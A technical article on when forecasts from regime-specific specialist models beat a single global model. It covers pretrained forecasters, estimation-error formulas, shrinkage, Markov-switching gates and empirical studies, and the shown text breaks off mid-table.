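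Identity inputs also have drawbacks. A new sensor has no trained label, so the model cannot forecast it as well until someone collects data and trains one. Labels also make the distinction between global and local models less clear. Montero-Manso and Hyndman point out that if a linear global model has a marker for each series, and that marker can change the weight on every past value, the model is equivalent to a set of local linear models. It then loses the benefit of pooling. Short labels in a shared network are a compromise, because each sensor adds only a few parameters of its own.

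### Pretrained forecasters as very large global models

A pretrained forecaster is a global model fitted to a huge, varied collection of series and then applied to new series without refitting. The review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes this "zero-shot" use as conditioning on the new series' observed history, and points to theory developed outside time series that interprets such behaviour as implicit Bayesian inference. The $\tanh$ rule above is a small example of the same idea, since it is a fixed function whose output depends on how strongly the window favours each regime.

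*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer, the type of network behind most of these forecasters, can approximate the ideal forecast as closely as desired when a linear relation changes at an unknown date. The ideal method fits an equation to the data since each possible date and averages the resulting forecasts, weighted by the probability of each date. The transformer can match this average closely, but its size has to grow with the number of possible dates.

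They also trained small transformers on artificial sequences with one change each. The networks came close to the ideal method, so the theoretical ability could be learned in this simple case. Networks that did not receive the date of the change hedged their forecasts before it and lost some accuracy even while the old relation still held. When Dudley and colleagues added known change dates to the input of an existing pretrained forecaster that already had the history, its forecasts of infectious disease and of market volatility around US central-bank announcements improved without retraining.

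*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) provides good evidence that one model can handle many types of series. It tested TimesFM-3, a commercial-scale model that Google released in August 2026, on 7,200 artificial series from nine known processes. Across 36 combinations of process and series length, TimesFM-3's error over 12 steps was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, while every classical method had at least 2.2 times the lowest error in at least one combination. The result doesn't extend to pretrained forecasters in general, because four others had worst cases between 2.18 and 3.06. Automatic ARIMA was also 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on data from a seasonal ARIMA process once the history covered at least four seasonal cycles.

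None of the nine processes switches between regimes. The closest is a single jump in level, ten times the size of the noise, 70% of the way through the history. TimesFM-3 had a lower error than every classical method with histories of 48 and 96 values, but not with 24 or 200. Its nominal 80% intervals contained 83–89% of outcomes and were about half as wide as the classical methods' intervals, which contained 97–100%. A jump that large is easy to see in the window, so the test measures how well a model adjusts to a new level and provides little evidence about how well it infers a hidden regime.

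### When old data point the wrong way

In *Conflicting History in Foundation Model Return Forecasts*, Bulut (2026) tested a case very close to the two-regime example. In one of the simulated markets, the median of the next return is 0.4 times the last return in one regime and −0.4 times in the other. Bulut built pairs of 256-return histories with the same recent returns and the same distribution for the next return. One history followed the current regime throughout, while the other began in the opposite regime and switched 16, 64 or 128 steps before the forecast. Any difference in expected error within a pair must come from the older returns.

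The test ran five pretrained forecasters, including TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2, on three simulated markets with both directions of change. In all 30 comparisons, conflicting history made the forecaster less likely to beat a constant forecast of zero at this signal strength. In the market with noise calibrated to a US stock fund, the forecasters beat zero on 80–96% of the stable histories. Their average gain on stable histories was 2.1 to 4.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), but with conflicting history the average ranged from a loss of 5.0 to a gain of 0.3.

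At 64 steps after the switch, a one-lag equation fitted only to the last 65 returns beat a forecast of zero on 99.5% of the histories, with an average gain of 5.4 basis points. The window therefore contained the information needed, and the pretrained models' losses at that point reflect how they used it. At 16 steps, the same equation lost 5.8 basis points because most of its data still came from the old regime. The switch hurt the performance of an equation fitted to all 256 returns more than it usually hurt that of the pretrained models.

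Discarding old data is a poor general remedy. On real returns for 56 assets, Bulut found that shortening the input from 256 returns to 64 raised the error of all five models, by 1.8 to 4.6 basis points. The models did not beat a forecast of zero at either length. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, likewise found that longer histories helped a pretrained model, Chronos, on US stocks. Its out-of-sample $R^2$ rose from −46.9% with five days of history to −1.4% with 512. A negative $R^2$ means that the model did worse than the baseline forecast. CatBoost, an ensemble of decision trees fitted to financial data, scored −0.03% with 512 days.

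A global model also cannot readily infer a relation that its training data hardly contained. Rahimikia and colleagues trained a smaller version of Chronos from scratch on financial data. With 512 days of history, a portfolio built from its forecasts returned 36.8% a year before trading costs, compared with 20.2% for the larger general-purpose version and 47.0% for CatBoost. A single model trained on all subjects may therefore be too broad, even if a single model for all stocks is not.

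### When the window cannot show what comes next

Traffic is a harder case, because the regime may change after the forecast is made. In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three pretrained forecasters on speeds from sensors on congestion-prone stretches of motorway. The models received 14 hours of readings and forecast up to an hour ahead. The researchers sorted the forecast periods into free flow (every speed above 55 mph), congestion (every speed below 25 mph) and transitions (everything else).

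On data from the San Francisco Bay Area, forecasts an hour ahead had an average error of about 3 mph overall but 11 mph in transitions. Chronos-Bolt's 90% prediction intervals contained as few as 55% of outcomes in transitions. In Los Angeles, the average error was about 6 mph overall and 10 mph in transitions. Free-flowing traffic dominates the averages, so the overall figures understate the error in transitions.

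These errors don't show that specialists would do better. A local method, a simple table of what followed similar past speeds at the same sensor, had almost the same average error in transitions as the pretrained models. Neither could predict which way traffic would turn. The sorting also uses the speeds that actually occurred, so it selects periods that were hard to predict. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could miss its 90% target on those periods.

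The intervals could still be improved. At many of these sensors, speeds cluster near 18 and 65 mph, but the pretrained models centre their intervals on a value in between. The historical table reproduces both clusters, and its intervals contained about 82% of outcomes in transitions. When Wang and colleagues replaced some of the forecasts sampled from Chronos-Bolt with draws from the sensor's own history, Chronos-Bolt's coverage in the Bay Area transitions rose from 55% to 71%. Across the models, this correction widened intervals by roughly 50–80%. The three forecasters were older models used without retraining or readings from neighbouring sensors, so a newer global model with both might need less correction.

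## How much data each specialist needs

Specialists can forecast worse than a global model, even one that cannot identify the current regime, because each specialist is trained on fewer observations. A global model compromises between groups that follow different rules, which creates a bias that more data of the same kind doesn't remove. Fitting each group separately removes this bias but increases estimation error, the extra forecast error caused by noise in a finite sample distorting the fitted coefficients.

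### The cost of estimating one rule

For a linear model, estimation error has a simple formula. Suppose the forecast is a weighted sum of $p$ predictors that vary normally around zero, and least squares estimates the weights from $n$ independent observations. If the noise has variance $s^2$, the expected squared error on a new case exceeds $s^2$ by

$$s^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}$$

Suppose a utility forecasts tomorrow's demand with 24 weights, one for each of the past day's hourly readings. A specialist fitted to 50 holidays has an excess error of $0.96\,s^2$, so its total error is almost double the noise. A specialist fitted to 1,250 working days has an excess error of only $0.02\,s^2$. A global model fitted to all 1,300 days also has an excess error of about $0.02\,s^2$, plus the error from its bias. On holidays, the specialist beats the global model only if that bias adds more than about $0.94\,s^2$.

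The number of weights matters as much as the number of days. With five weights instead of 24, the holiday specialist's excess drops to $0.11\,s^2$. These figures assume independent observations, but observations from overlapping windows are dependent.

### Where separate fitting overtakes pooling

Medical researchers meet the same problem when several studies measure the same outcome and the same predictors. They can merge the studies and fit one model, or fit a model to each study and average the predictions. Guan, Parmigiani and Patil (2019), in *Merging versus Ensembling in Multi-Study Machine Learning*, worked out when each method has the lower expected error. With one predictor, their model for study $k$ is

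$$y = (\beta + \gamma_k)\,x + \varepsilon$$

where $\beta$ is the average slope, $\gamma_k$ is the study's own deviation from it, with variance $\tau^2$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $s^2$. If the slopes barely differ, merging is more accurate. As $\tau^2$ rises, it reaches a transition point beyond which separate fitting is more accurate.

When there are many studies of $n$ observations each, the predictor is normal with variance $v$, and all the fitted models have equal weight, the transition point approaches

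$$\tau^2 = \frac{s^2}{(n-2)\,v}$$

With $s^2$ and $v$ both equal to 1, the threshold is 0.10 for 12 observations per study and 0.02 for 52. The standard deviation of the slopes therefore has to reach about 0.32 with the small studies but only 0.14 with the larger ones. Noisier outcomes raise the threshold, and a predictor that varies more lowers it because the same number of observations then gives a more precise estimate of each slope.

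When several predictors have effects that vary by different amounts, Guan and colleagues obtain a range instead of a single transition point. Merging predicts better below the range and separate fitting predicts better above it, but the theorem does not determine which is better inside it. Weighting the separate models unequally can also improve their combined predictions. The best weight for each model is inversely proportional to its expected squared error, so models from small or uninformative studies count for less. The transition point under any fixed set of weights is therefore an upper bound on the transition point under the best weights.

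Applying this theory to specialists requires care because its test cases come from a new study. No specialist matches that study, so the ensemble averages all the learners. The merged slope is also an average of the separate slopes, but it gives more weight to studies in which the predictor varied more. The two methods therefore differ only in their weights, and the choice between them matters little when there are many studies. With 100 studies of 12 observations and a slope variance of 0.3, the new study's unknown deviation adds 0.30 to the squared error of both methods. Beyond that, merging adds 0.0043 and ensembling adds 0.0040.

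### When each specialist forecasts its own group

The choice between specialists and a global model matters much more when a gate can send each case to the right specialist. We keep the same one-predictor model, but now assume that the new case comes from one of the $K$ groups in the training data and that the gate never makes a mistake.

A specialist's slope has an estimation variance of $s^2/\sum x^2$, which averages $s^2/((n-2)v)$ over possible samples. Multiplying by the predictor's variance gives the effect on a forecast:

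$$\text{specialist's excess error} = \frac{s^2}{n-2}$$

The pooled slope is close to the average of the $K$ slopes. The group being forecast contributes one of them, which brings the average slightly closer to its own slope. Averaged over groups, the excess error is therefore approximately

$$\text{pooled excess error} \approx \tau^2 v\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right) + \frac{s^2}{nK}$$

The last term is the estimation error of a slope fitted to all $nK$ observations. As the number of groups grows, this term approaches zero and the factor in brackets approaches one. The specialists then beat the global model when $\tau^2 v$ exceeds $s^2/(n-2)$, which is the same threshold as before.

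The size of the gain is very different, however. With 100 groups of 12 observations and a slope variance of 0.3, the pooled model's excess error is 0.30 and the specialists' is 0.10. If all groups share the same slope, using specialists adds at most 0.10 to the error, whereas the excess error from pooling grows without limit as the slopes move apart.

With $p$ independent predictors whose weights all vary equally across groups, the threshold for each weight becomes $s^2/((n-p-1)v)$. For 12 observations, it is 0.17 with five predictors, compared with 0.10 with one. Specialists with more predictors therefore need more data or larger differences between groups. Under these assumptions, a specialist's expected error is finite only if it has more than $p+1$ observations.

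### Boosting and random forests

*Multi-Study Boosting* (Shyr, Sur and colleagues, 2022) extends the trade-off and its transition point from least squares to boosting, which builds a model in small steps by repeatedly fitting a simple learner to the remaining errors. The formula covers linear learners, such as smoothing splines. The studies' shared relation can be curved, but each study's deviation from it must still be linear in the predictors. Simulations agreed with the formula, and the researchers used it to choose between merging and ensembling on breast-cancer gene data. Because too many steps cause overfitting, they let the merged model and each separate model stop after different numbers of steps. As in the earlier work, the ensemble averages models to predict for new studies.

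Highly flexible learners can predict better when the data are split, even if every regime follows the same rule. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which divides the cases into small cells and predicts from the outcomes in each cell. Ramchandran, Mukherjee and Parmigiani (2021), in *Cross-Cluster Weighted Forests*, studied a simplified forest on data whose clusters follow the same rule but occupy different regions. As the data grow, separate forests for the clusters reach a root-mean-square error 29% below that of one forest fitted to everything. The specialization gap is zero here, so the gain comes entirely from reducing the single forest's fitting error. The theory assumes outcomes without noise, so it leaves out much of the error that small samples usually cause.

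Their simulations included noise and gave every method the same total number of trees. Ensembles of forests fitted to automatically found clusters had lower errors than a single forest, in some cases by more than 20%. Forests fitted to random parts of the data also beat the single forest, though generally by less than those fitted to clusters. Random splitting also helped with the M4 series.

### Panels of economic series

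Economists call a collection of series observed over the same periods a panel. In *Forecasting with panel data*, Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024) compare a local model for each series with a pooled model. They derive the balance between estimation error and differences in coefficients for a general linear regression, which can include past values of the series. They note that the theory applies equally to known groups, such as industries.

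If each series has $T$ observations, the average excess error is $h/T$ for the separate models and $\Delta$ for the pooled model. The term $h$ measures how much estimation noise affects the forecasts, and $\Delta$ measures how much the series' coefficients differ, taking into account any relation between the coefficients and the predictors. With many series, the pooled model is more accurate on average if $\Delta < h/T$. Longer records shrink $h/T$ towards zero, but neither longer records nor more series remove $\Delta$, so with enough history the separate models are on average at least as accurate as the pooled one.

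The result also depends on current conditions. For a model with an intercept and one outside predictor, $h/T$ is roughly

$$\frac{s^2}{T}\left(1+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\operatorname{var}(x)}\right)$$

When the predictor is at its average, the excess error is $s^2/T$. The error is twice as large when the predictor is one standard deviation from its average, and five times as large when it is two away. A specialist with a short record is least reliable in conditions its group has rarely experienced, which is often when a good forecast matters most.

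### Shrinking specialists towards a shared model

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between full separation and full pooling. Shrinkage moves each specialist part of the way towards the shared model. If the predictors are unaffected by past outcomes, the specialist's estimation error and the pooled model's bias are unrelated, and the best common weight on the specialists is

$$\omega = \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + h/T}$$

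The rest of the weight goes to the pooled forecast. The table applies this to the one-predictor example with many groups of 12 observations and $s^2 = v = 1$, where $h/T$ is 0.10 and $\Delta$ is the slope variance.

| Slope variance | Specialists' excess error | Pooled excess error | Weight on specialists | Blend's excess error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
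| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.075 |

Blending helps most at the transition point, where it halves the excess error of either method. Far from that point, one of the two methods is already close to the best available. The pooled model still improves the blend even when it is much worse than the specialists, because its errors have a different cause.

In practice, a forecaster has to estimate the weight from the same limited data. A common weight for the whole collection is easier to estimate than a separate weight for each series, but it ignores differences in how noisy and how informative each series is. Empirical Bayes methods account for these differences by estimating how much the true coefficients vary across the collection, then pulling each series' coefficients towards the collection's average. The pull is stronger when the series is noisy or its record is short, and weaker when coefficients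 differ greatly across the collection. Coefficients of the same series can move by different amounts, so a well-estimated one can barely change.

Another compromise is to share some coefficients and let others vary. In a fixed-effects model, each series has its own intercept, or base level, but all series share the same slopes. This adds only one coefficient per series to the global model, and it may be enough specialization for substations that differ in size but respond alike to temperature. Nibbering (2019) uses cross-validation, which tests models on data not used to fit them, to choose which other series to pool with each target series. Fine-tuning a pretrained global model on one group's data also lets the specialist use patterns learned from other series.

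### What happened with house prices and inflation

Pesaran and colleagues first tested the methods on simulated panels of 100 series, with three levels of difference between the series. Only the intercepts differed at the first level, and the slopes differed as well at the other two. The figures below are for predictors one standard deviation from their averages.

With 20 observations per series, pooling reduced the squared error by 26% relative to separate models when only the intercepts differed, but increased it by 5% when the slopes differed most. With 100 observations, pooling increased the error in both cases, by 7% and 57% respectively. Empirical Bayes reduced the error by 12–20% with 20 observations and by 0.5–2% with 100. On average, it did no worse than separate models in any of the published simulations. In an earlier simulation study, Trapani and Urga also favoured shrinkage when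 series differed greatly, but found pooled models most accurate when the differences were mild.

The researchers then forecast quarterly house-price changes in 362 US metropolitan areas and monthly changes in up to 187 components of the US consumer price index. They fitted the models in both applications to the most recent 60 observations. The house-price model was small, with an intercept and four weights on past price changes in the area itself, its neighbours, its region and the country. The table compares pooling and empirical Bayes with separate models for each series.

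| Compared with separate models | House prices, pooled | House prices, empirical Bayes | Consumer prices, pooled | Consumer prices, empirical Bayes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Change in average squared error | −8% | −10% | −12% | −11% |
| Share of series with a lower error | 61% | 94% | 44% | 98% |
| Series with a significantly lower error | 60 | 209 | 35 | 134 |
| Series with a significantly higher error | 6 | 2 | 60 | 0 |

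For consumer prices, pooling reduced the average error even though it made forecasts worse for more than half of the series. The average gives most weight to series with large errors, and some of those must have improved a lot. A forecaster who looked only at the average might pool dozens of components that separate models forecast significantly better. Empirical Bayes had nearly the same average error, but it did significantly worse than separate models on hardly any components.

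Separate models were the least accurate of the eight methods for 57% of metropolitan areas and 44% of price components. The formulas predict this weakness for a record of only 60 observations. Separate models did much better on house prices when the predictors were close to their recent averages, where estimation error is smallest. In those periods, the pooled model's error was 16% higher than theirs, although the simulations showed no comparable reversal.

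These comparisons test one model per series against various degrees of sharing. They don't test specialists for groups of series, which would each have more data but might still combine series with different rules. They also don't use a gate, because each series' identity is known.

### Specialists for industries

Stock returns provide a test in which each specialist covers a group of firms. Returns are extremely noisy, so more data is needed to justify splitting, but investors have good reasons to expect a bank's shares and an oil producer's to respond differently to the same accounting figures. Hanauer, Soebhag, Stam and Hoogteijling (2025) compared three designs in *Do Machine Learning Models Need to Be Sector Experts?* The generalist learns from all stocks, each specialist learns from one of 12 industries, and the hybrid learns from all stocks using data processed by industry in the same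 way as the specialists' data.

That processing expresses returns and firm characteristics relative to the industry, as Quantpedia's *Are Sector-Specific Machine Learning Models Better Than Generalists?* explains. The model can then learn, for example, what it means for a firm to be cheap compared with its competitors. The hybrid is still a global model, but its inputs contain information about industry membership.

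The US data run from 1957 to 2023 and include 153 characteristics per firm. LeCompte's *Industry Expert Versus Generalist Financial AIs* uses penalised linear regressions, boosted trees, small neural networks and an average of the three. Average industry weights range from 22.5% for technology to 1.4% for durable goods, so a specialist in a small industry has to estimate the effects of the same 153 characteristics from a small fraction of the data.

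According to the paper's abstract, which Quantpedia reprints, the hybrid outperformed the specialists out of sample. Portfolios based on the hybrid had lower risk and higher Sharpe ratios, a measure of return relative to volatility, than portfolios based on either alternative. International data supported these findings. The paper attributes the result to combining industry awareness with larger samples.

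Comparing the hybrid with the specialists shows more about the value of data than comparing it with the generalist, because the hybrid and the specialists process the data in the same way. They differ mainly in whether an industry's model can learn from other industries, and the hybrid, which allows this, performed better. If industries do follow different rules, the differences were too small to make up for the specialists' smaller samples. The hybrid's advantage over the generalist must come from the processing instead. Some of that advantage may reflect safer portfolios more than better forecasts, since Quantpedia notes that the generalist's portfolios made unintended bets on whole sectors.

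*Predicting stock returns with machine learning* (Witter, 2025), a master's thesis supervised by Hanauer, reached a similar conclusion using only neural networks. One network for all US stocks predicted differences in returns better than networks fitted to individual sectors. The sector networks lagged most in the early years of the 1994–2022 out-of-sample period, when less history was available. Witter attributes the single network's advantage to the sectors' small samples, which force each sector network either to be simpler or to have less reliable estimates.

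Another study, *Uncovering sparsity and heterogeneity in firm-level return predictability using machine learning*, by Evgeniou, Guecioueur and Prieto, reports that treating groups of firms differently improved out-of-sample forecasts of next month's returns. Guecioueur describes grouping firms either by industry code or by automatically clustering similar ones. Their models are based on the lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to exactly zero. A specialist with few nonzero weights needs far fewer observations than a neural network does. This may explain why splitting the firms helped here, although the studies also differ in their groups and data.

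## Choosing the specialist and the cost of choosing wrongly

A firm's industry code determines which industry specialist should forecast its returns. A recession that may have begun last month has no such label, so the gate has to infer the regime from data and will sometimes be wrong. How much these mistakes affect forecast accuracy depends on how far apart the specialists' forecasts are and on whether the gate uses one specialist or a weighted average.

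### One round of the filter

The gate in a Markov-switching model is a calculation called the filter, which updates the probability of every regime each time a new observation arrives. Let $\xi_{i,t-1}$ be the probability of regime $i$ after the previous observation, and $p_{ij}$ the probability of moving from regime $i$ to regime $j$. Let $\eta_{j,t}$ be the probability density that regime $j$'s model gave to the new observation. In the notation of Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, the updated probability of regime $j$ is

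$$\xi_{j,t} = \frac{\eta_{j,t}\sum_i p_{ij}\,\xi_{i,t-1}}{\sum_l \eta_{l,t}\sum_i p_{il}\,\xi_{i,t-1}}$$

The inner sum carries the old probabilities forward one period. Multiplying by $\eta_{j,t}$ gives more weight to the regimes under which the new observation was more likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose quarterly growth averages 1% in expansions and −1% in recessions, with normal noise of standard deviation one percentage point. An expansion continues into the next quarter with probability 0.95 and a recession with probability 0.80. After last quarter's figures, the probability of recession was 0.10. Growth this quarter is −0.5%.

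| Step | Expansion | Recession |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability after last quarter | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Carried forward | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Density of −0.5% growth | 0.130 | 0.352 |
| Product of the two rows above | 0.113 | 0.044 |
| Divided by the total, 0.157 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The 0.125 is the chance that an existing recession continued, $0.10 \times 0.80$, plus the chance that a new one began, $0.90 \times 0.05$. Growth of −0.5% is 2.7 times as likely under the recession model as under the expansion model, but recession is still less likely than expansion because its probability was only 0.125 beforehand. If growth stays at −0.5%, the probability of recession rises to 0.49 after the second quarter in a row and 0.66 after the third. A gate with hard selection would therefore keep using the expansion specialist until the third such quarter.

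The total in the last row, 0.157, is the density that the whole model gave to the new observation. Hamilton estimates the model by finding the parameters that maximise the sum of the logarithms of these totals, so the specialists and the gate are fitted together. The same method can produce "smoothed" probabilities, which use later observations to judge which regime held at an earlier date. These are useful for studying past regimes, but using them in the gate during a forecasting test would give the model information from the future.

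Filardo's *Choosing Information Variables for Transition Probabilities* describes models in which the transition probabilities vary with leading indicators or the strength of the economy, so the gate can react before the series itself changes. But most records contain few regime changes from which to estimate such effects. Hamilton notes that most applications therefore keep the transition probabilities constant and use only two or three regimes.

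### Why a correct diagnosis loses value with the horizon

A forecast for next year needs the regime that will hold next year. With two regimes, the probability of recession $h$ quarters ahead is

$$\pi + (p_{11}+p_{22}-1)^h\,(\xi-\pi)$$

where $\xi$ is today's probability of recession, $p_{11}$ and $p_{22}$ are the probabilities that an expansion and a recession continue, and $\pi$ is the long-run share of quarters in recession. In the example, $\pi = 0.05/0.25 = 0.20$ and the term in the first brackets is 0.75. Each additional quarter therefore removes a quarter of the remaining distance from the long-run value.

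The last column of the table shows how much of the specialization gap a forecaster could close by knowing today's regime with certainty. The full gap is the improvement from knowing the target quarter's regime instead of only its long-run probability, and it equals $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 2^2 = 0.64$.

| Quarters ahead | Recession probability, starting from 0.28 | Recession probability, starting from certainty | Share of gap closed by knowing today's regime |
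|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 10% |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 1% |
| Long run | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0% |

The share falls as $0.75^{2h}$ because the gap depends on squared differences. Even knowing the current regime perfectly helps little a year ahead, so a better gate can't give the specialists much advantage at that horizon. When the regimes are lasting types of series, identifying the type correctly doesn't become less useful as the horizon grows.

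A hidden regime can also determine the weights on forecasts that are not themselves based on regimes. Elliott and Timmermann (2005), in *Optimal Forecast Combination Under Regime Switching*, combined survey forecasts with forecasts from time-series models, using weights that changed with the hidden regime. The method performed well for a variety of macroeconomic variables. A later extension, *Optimal Forecast Combination*, covers the case where forecasts that are too high are penalized differently from forecasts that are too low, and examines how the best weights depend on the transition probabilities and the starting regime.

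### How accurate the gate has to be

The series whose multiplier is 0.8 in one regime and −0.8 in the other shows how many mistakes the specialists can tolerate. Suppose the gate identifies the current regime correctly with probability $p$, whatever the last value was. With the correct specialist, the expected squared error is 1. The wrong specialist's forecast is off by a further 1.6 times the last value, which adds $1.6^2 \times 2.78 = 7.11$. Hard selection therefore has an error of

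$$1 + 7.11\,(1-p)$$

Soft weighting gives weight $p$ to the specialist that the gate favours and $1-p$ to the other. Its error is

$$1 + 7.11\,p(1-p) = 1 + 1.78 \cdot 4p(1-p)$$

| Probability that the gate is right | Hard selection | Soft weighting |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 4.56 | 2.78 |
| 0.60 | 3.84 | 2.71 |
| 0.75 | 2.78 | 2.33 |
| 0.90 | 1.71 | 1.64 |
| 0.95 | 1.36 | 1.34 |
| 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

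The global rule that uses only the last value has an error of 2.78. Hard selection beats it only if the gate is right more than 75% of the time, while soft weighting is never worse than the rule. The linear global rule that uses the last two values has an error of 1.64. To beat it, soft weighting needs a gate that is right more than 90% of the time, and hard selection needs 91%. With a gate that is right 80% of the time, the specialists would therefore beat the first rule but lose to the second, although both are very simple global models.

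The 75% threshold applies only when the regimes are equally common. If the window contains no sign of the regime and one regime is active for a share $\pi$ of the time, hard selection beats the best shared rule only when the gate is wrong less than $\pi(1-\pi)$ of the time. This assumes that the gate's mistakes are unrelated to the distance between the specialists' forecasts. In the electricity example, holidays make up 4% of days, so the gate must be wrong on fewer than 3.84% of days. A gate that always chose the working-day specialist would be right on 96% of days but still do worse than the global model, because its 4% error rate is above that limit.

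The error of soft weighting also depends on more than the gate's accuracy. Suppose a gate is certain of the regime half of the time and gives each specialist equal weight the other half. If it had to choose one specialist, it would be right 75% of the time. Its error with soft weighting is the average of 1 and 2.78, or 1.89, compared with 2.33 for a gate that is 75% sure every time. Hard selection has an error of 2.78 with either gate because it ignores the gate's confidence.

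The advantage of soft weighting depends on honest probabilities. If the gate gives its favoured specialist weight $w$ but is right with probability $p$, the error becomes

$$1 + 7.11\,\big[\,p(1-p) + (w-p)^2\,\big]$$

A gate that is right 70% of the time but always gives its chosen specialist a weight of 0.99 has an error of 3.09. That is worse than the one-lag global rule and almost as bad as hard selection, the extreme case of overconfidence, where $w$ is always 1 and the error is 3.13. With a weight of 0.70, the same specialists and diagnoses would give an error of 2.49.

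### Recent errors as evidence

A simple gate favours whichever specialist has forecast best lately. It may seem to use different evidence from a gate that looks at the input window, but the two can be equivalent. In the two-regime series, the squared errors of the −0.8 and 0.8 specialists at one step differ by

$$(y_t+0.8\,y_{t-1})^2-(y_t-0.8\,y_{t-1})^2 = 3.2\,y_t\,y_{t-1}$$

The sum of this over the window is 3.2 times $S$, the sum of products that the ideal global rule uses to infer the regime. The specialists' recent errors therefore contain exactly the same information about the regime as the window does. The Markov filter also uses past errors, since $\eta_{j,t}$ is high when regime $j$'s forecast was close. Its transition probabilities determine how quickly old evidence loses weight.

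A gate of this kind always reacts late, because its weights can't change until at least one specialist has forecast poorly. A gate with an outside input can avoid this delay if the input changes before the forecasts get worse. For example, the calendar shows that a day is a holiday before anyone sees that day's demand.

But more elaborate weights are not necessarily better. Guidolin and Na (2008), in *The Economic and Statistical Value of Forecast Combinations Under Regime Switching*, found that the best combinations for choosing investment portfolios estimated few or no weights and, in practice, used relative past performance. A rule with almost nothing to estimate has little room to overfit, though it may react late.

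### A learned gate with frozen specialists

An experiment from August 2026 separates the quality of the gate from the quality of the specialists. Rajabi and Salehi (2026), in *A Context-aware Gated Convex Mixtures of LSTM Experts for Nonlinear System Identification*, used an artificial series, NARMA-10, in which each value depends on roughly the last ten values of the series and of an outside input. They created regimes by periodically changing the equation's coefficients. The specialists were LSTMs, a type of recurrent neural network, and all forecast one step ahead.

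Rajabi and Salehi compared two ways of weighting the specialists. The reactive rule lowers each specialist's weight in proportion to its latest squared errors, then adjusts the weights so that none is negative and they sum to one. A researcher has to set the size of the reductions by hand. The learned gate is a small neural network that calculates the weights from the same window of recent values that the specialists receive, covering the series and its input. It is trained to minimise the error of the combined forecast.

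In the main comparison, each specialist was trained on its own regime and then frozen, so both methods weighted the same forecasts. In another comparison, all the networks were trained on data that contained every regime. The table gives mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000, over the whole test and in a short period after each switch.

| Training of the networks | Weights | Whole test | After a switch |
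|---|---|---:|---:|
| One regime each, then frozen | Reactive | 8.18 | 8.53 |
| One regime each, then frozen | Learned gate | 1.61 | 3.27 |
| All regimes | Reactive | 1.97 | 4.07 |
| All regimes | Learned gate | 1.67 | 3.23 |

With frozen specialists, the learned gate reduced the error by a factor of 5.07 overall and 2.61 after switches. Its error after a switch was still twice its overall error, probably because its window then contains mostly data from the old regime. The reactive rule's error was nearly as high over the whole test as just after switches, which suggests its weights were poor most of the time, not just slow to change. A different hand-set step size might have reduced its error.

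The lower half of the table suggests that the fivefold difference is not a gain from specialization. With a learned gate, the specialists' overall error was only 3% below that of networks trained on all regimes, and their error after switches was about 1% higher. With reactive weights, the specialists did four times worse than the networks trained on all regimes. The two comparisons may differ in other details, but the pattern makes sense. Networks that have learned every regime make similar forecasts, so poor weights add little error, whereas specialists need a good gate to match those networks.

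The switching tests also included no single network, so they can't show whether either mixture beat a global model. On a version of the series with no regimes, a reactive mixture of three LSTMs had 46% lower error than one LSTM over 300 test steps. Regimes can't explain that improvement, which must come from averaging or from the extra parameters.

### Predicting which forecaster will do well

A gate can weight forecasters by their predicted errors instead of relying on errors that have already accumulated. Pfeffer, Kruijssen and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Inference via Performance Forecasting in Decentralized Learning Networks*, did this for Allora, a network that pools forecasts from independent participants. They fitted boosted decision trees to predict how well each participant would do at the next step, then weighted the forecasts accordingly. The baseline used a moving average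 of each participant's past performance.

In a simulated market, three of the ten participants were each accurate in only one condition: rising prices, falling prices or no trend. The mean logarithm of the squared error was 0.57 with predicted performance and 1.09 with the moving average. The design favoured prediction because trends typically lasted about five steps, while the evidence in the moving average was about nine steps old on average. A trend had therefore often ended by the time the moving average identified the right participant.

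The gains were smaller on live forecasts of the price of the cryptocurrency ether at five-minute intervals in June 2025. Participants' predicted accuracy was only weakly related to their actual accuracy. Predicting a participant's accuracy relative to the others worked better than predicting its absolute error, which also depends on how hard the price is to forecast at that moment. Pfeffer and colleagues also had to choose between a global model and specialists within the gate, fitting either one performance model for all participants or one for each. For absolute errors, the single model did better with 1,000 training steps, but separate models could beat it with 3,000 or more.

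*Conditional rotation between forecasting models* (Zhu and Timmermann, 2022) derives conditions under which a gate improves accuracy by switching between forecasts, using variables that track which forecast is currently better. These conditions depend on how informative the tracking variables are and on the accuracy of the predictors inside the underlying models.

### Past accuracy under similar conditions

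A gate can also look for past periods that resemble the present instead of the most recent ones. Oelrich, Villani and Ankargren (2021), in *Local prediction pools*, let the forecaster choose a few variables that might affect which model does best, such as inflation or the weather. The gate then finds all past dates on which these variables were within a set distance of their current values. Each model's weight is proportional to the product of the probability densities it gave to the outcomes on those dates:

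$$w_k \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{similar dates}} \log p_k(y_i)\Big)$$

If there are no similar dates, every model gets the same weight, so an unfamiliar situation produces a plain average instead of heavy reliance on what may be the wrong model. The weights become more unequal as relevant evidence accumulates. Narrowing the distance within which dates count as similar selects more relevant dates but fewer of them, the same tradeoff as in choosing the size of a specialist's training set.

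The researchers tested the method on quarterly US data for 2010–2019 with four statistical models, and on daily bike rentals with three. The table gives total log scores, where higher is better. The global pool uses one set of weights, chosen for the best past performance on all dates. The weights in the last column are chosen the same way, but using only similar dates.

| Forecast | Equal weights | Global pool | Weights from local accuracy | Locally optimised weights |
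|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
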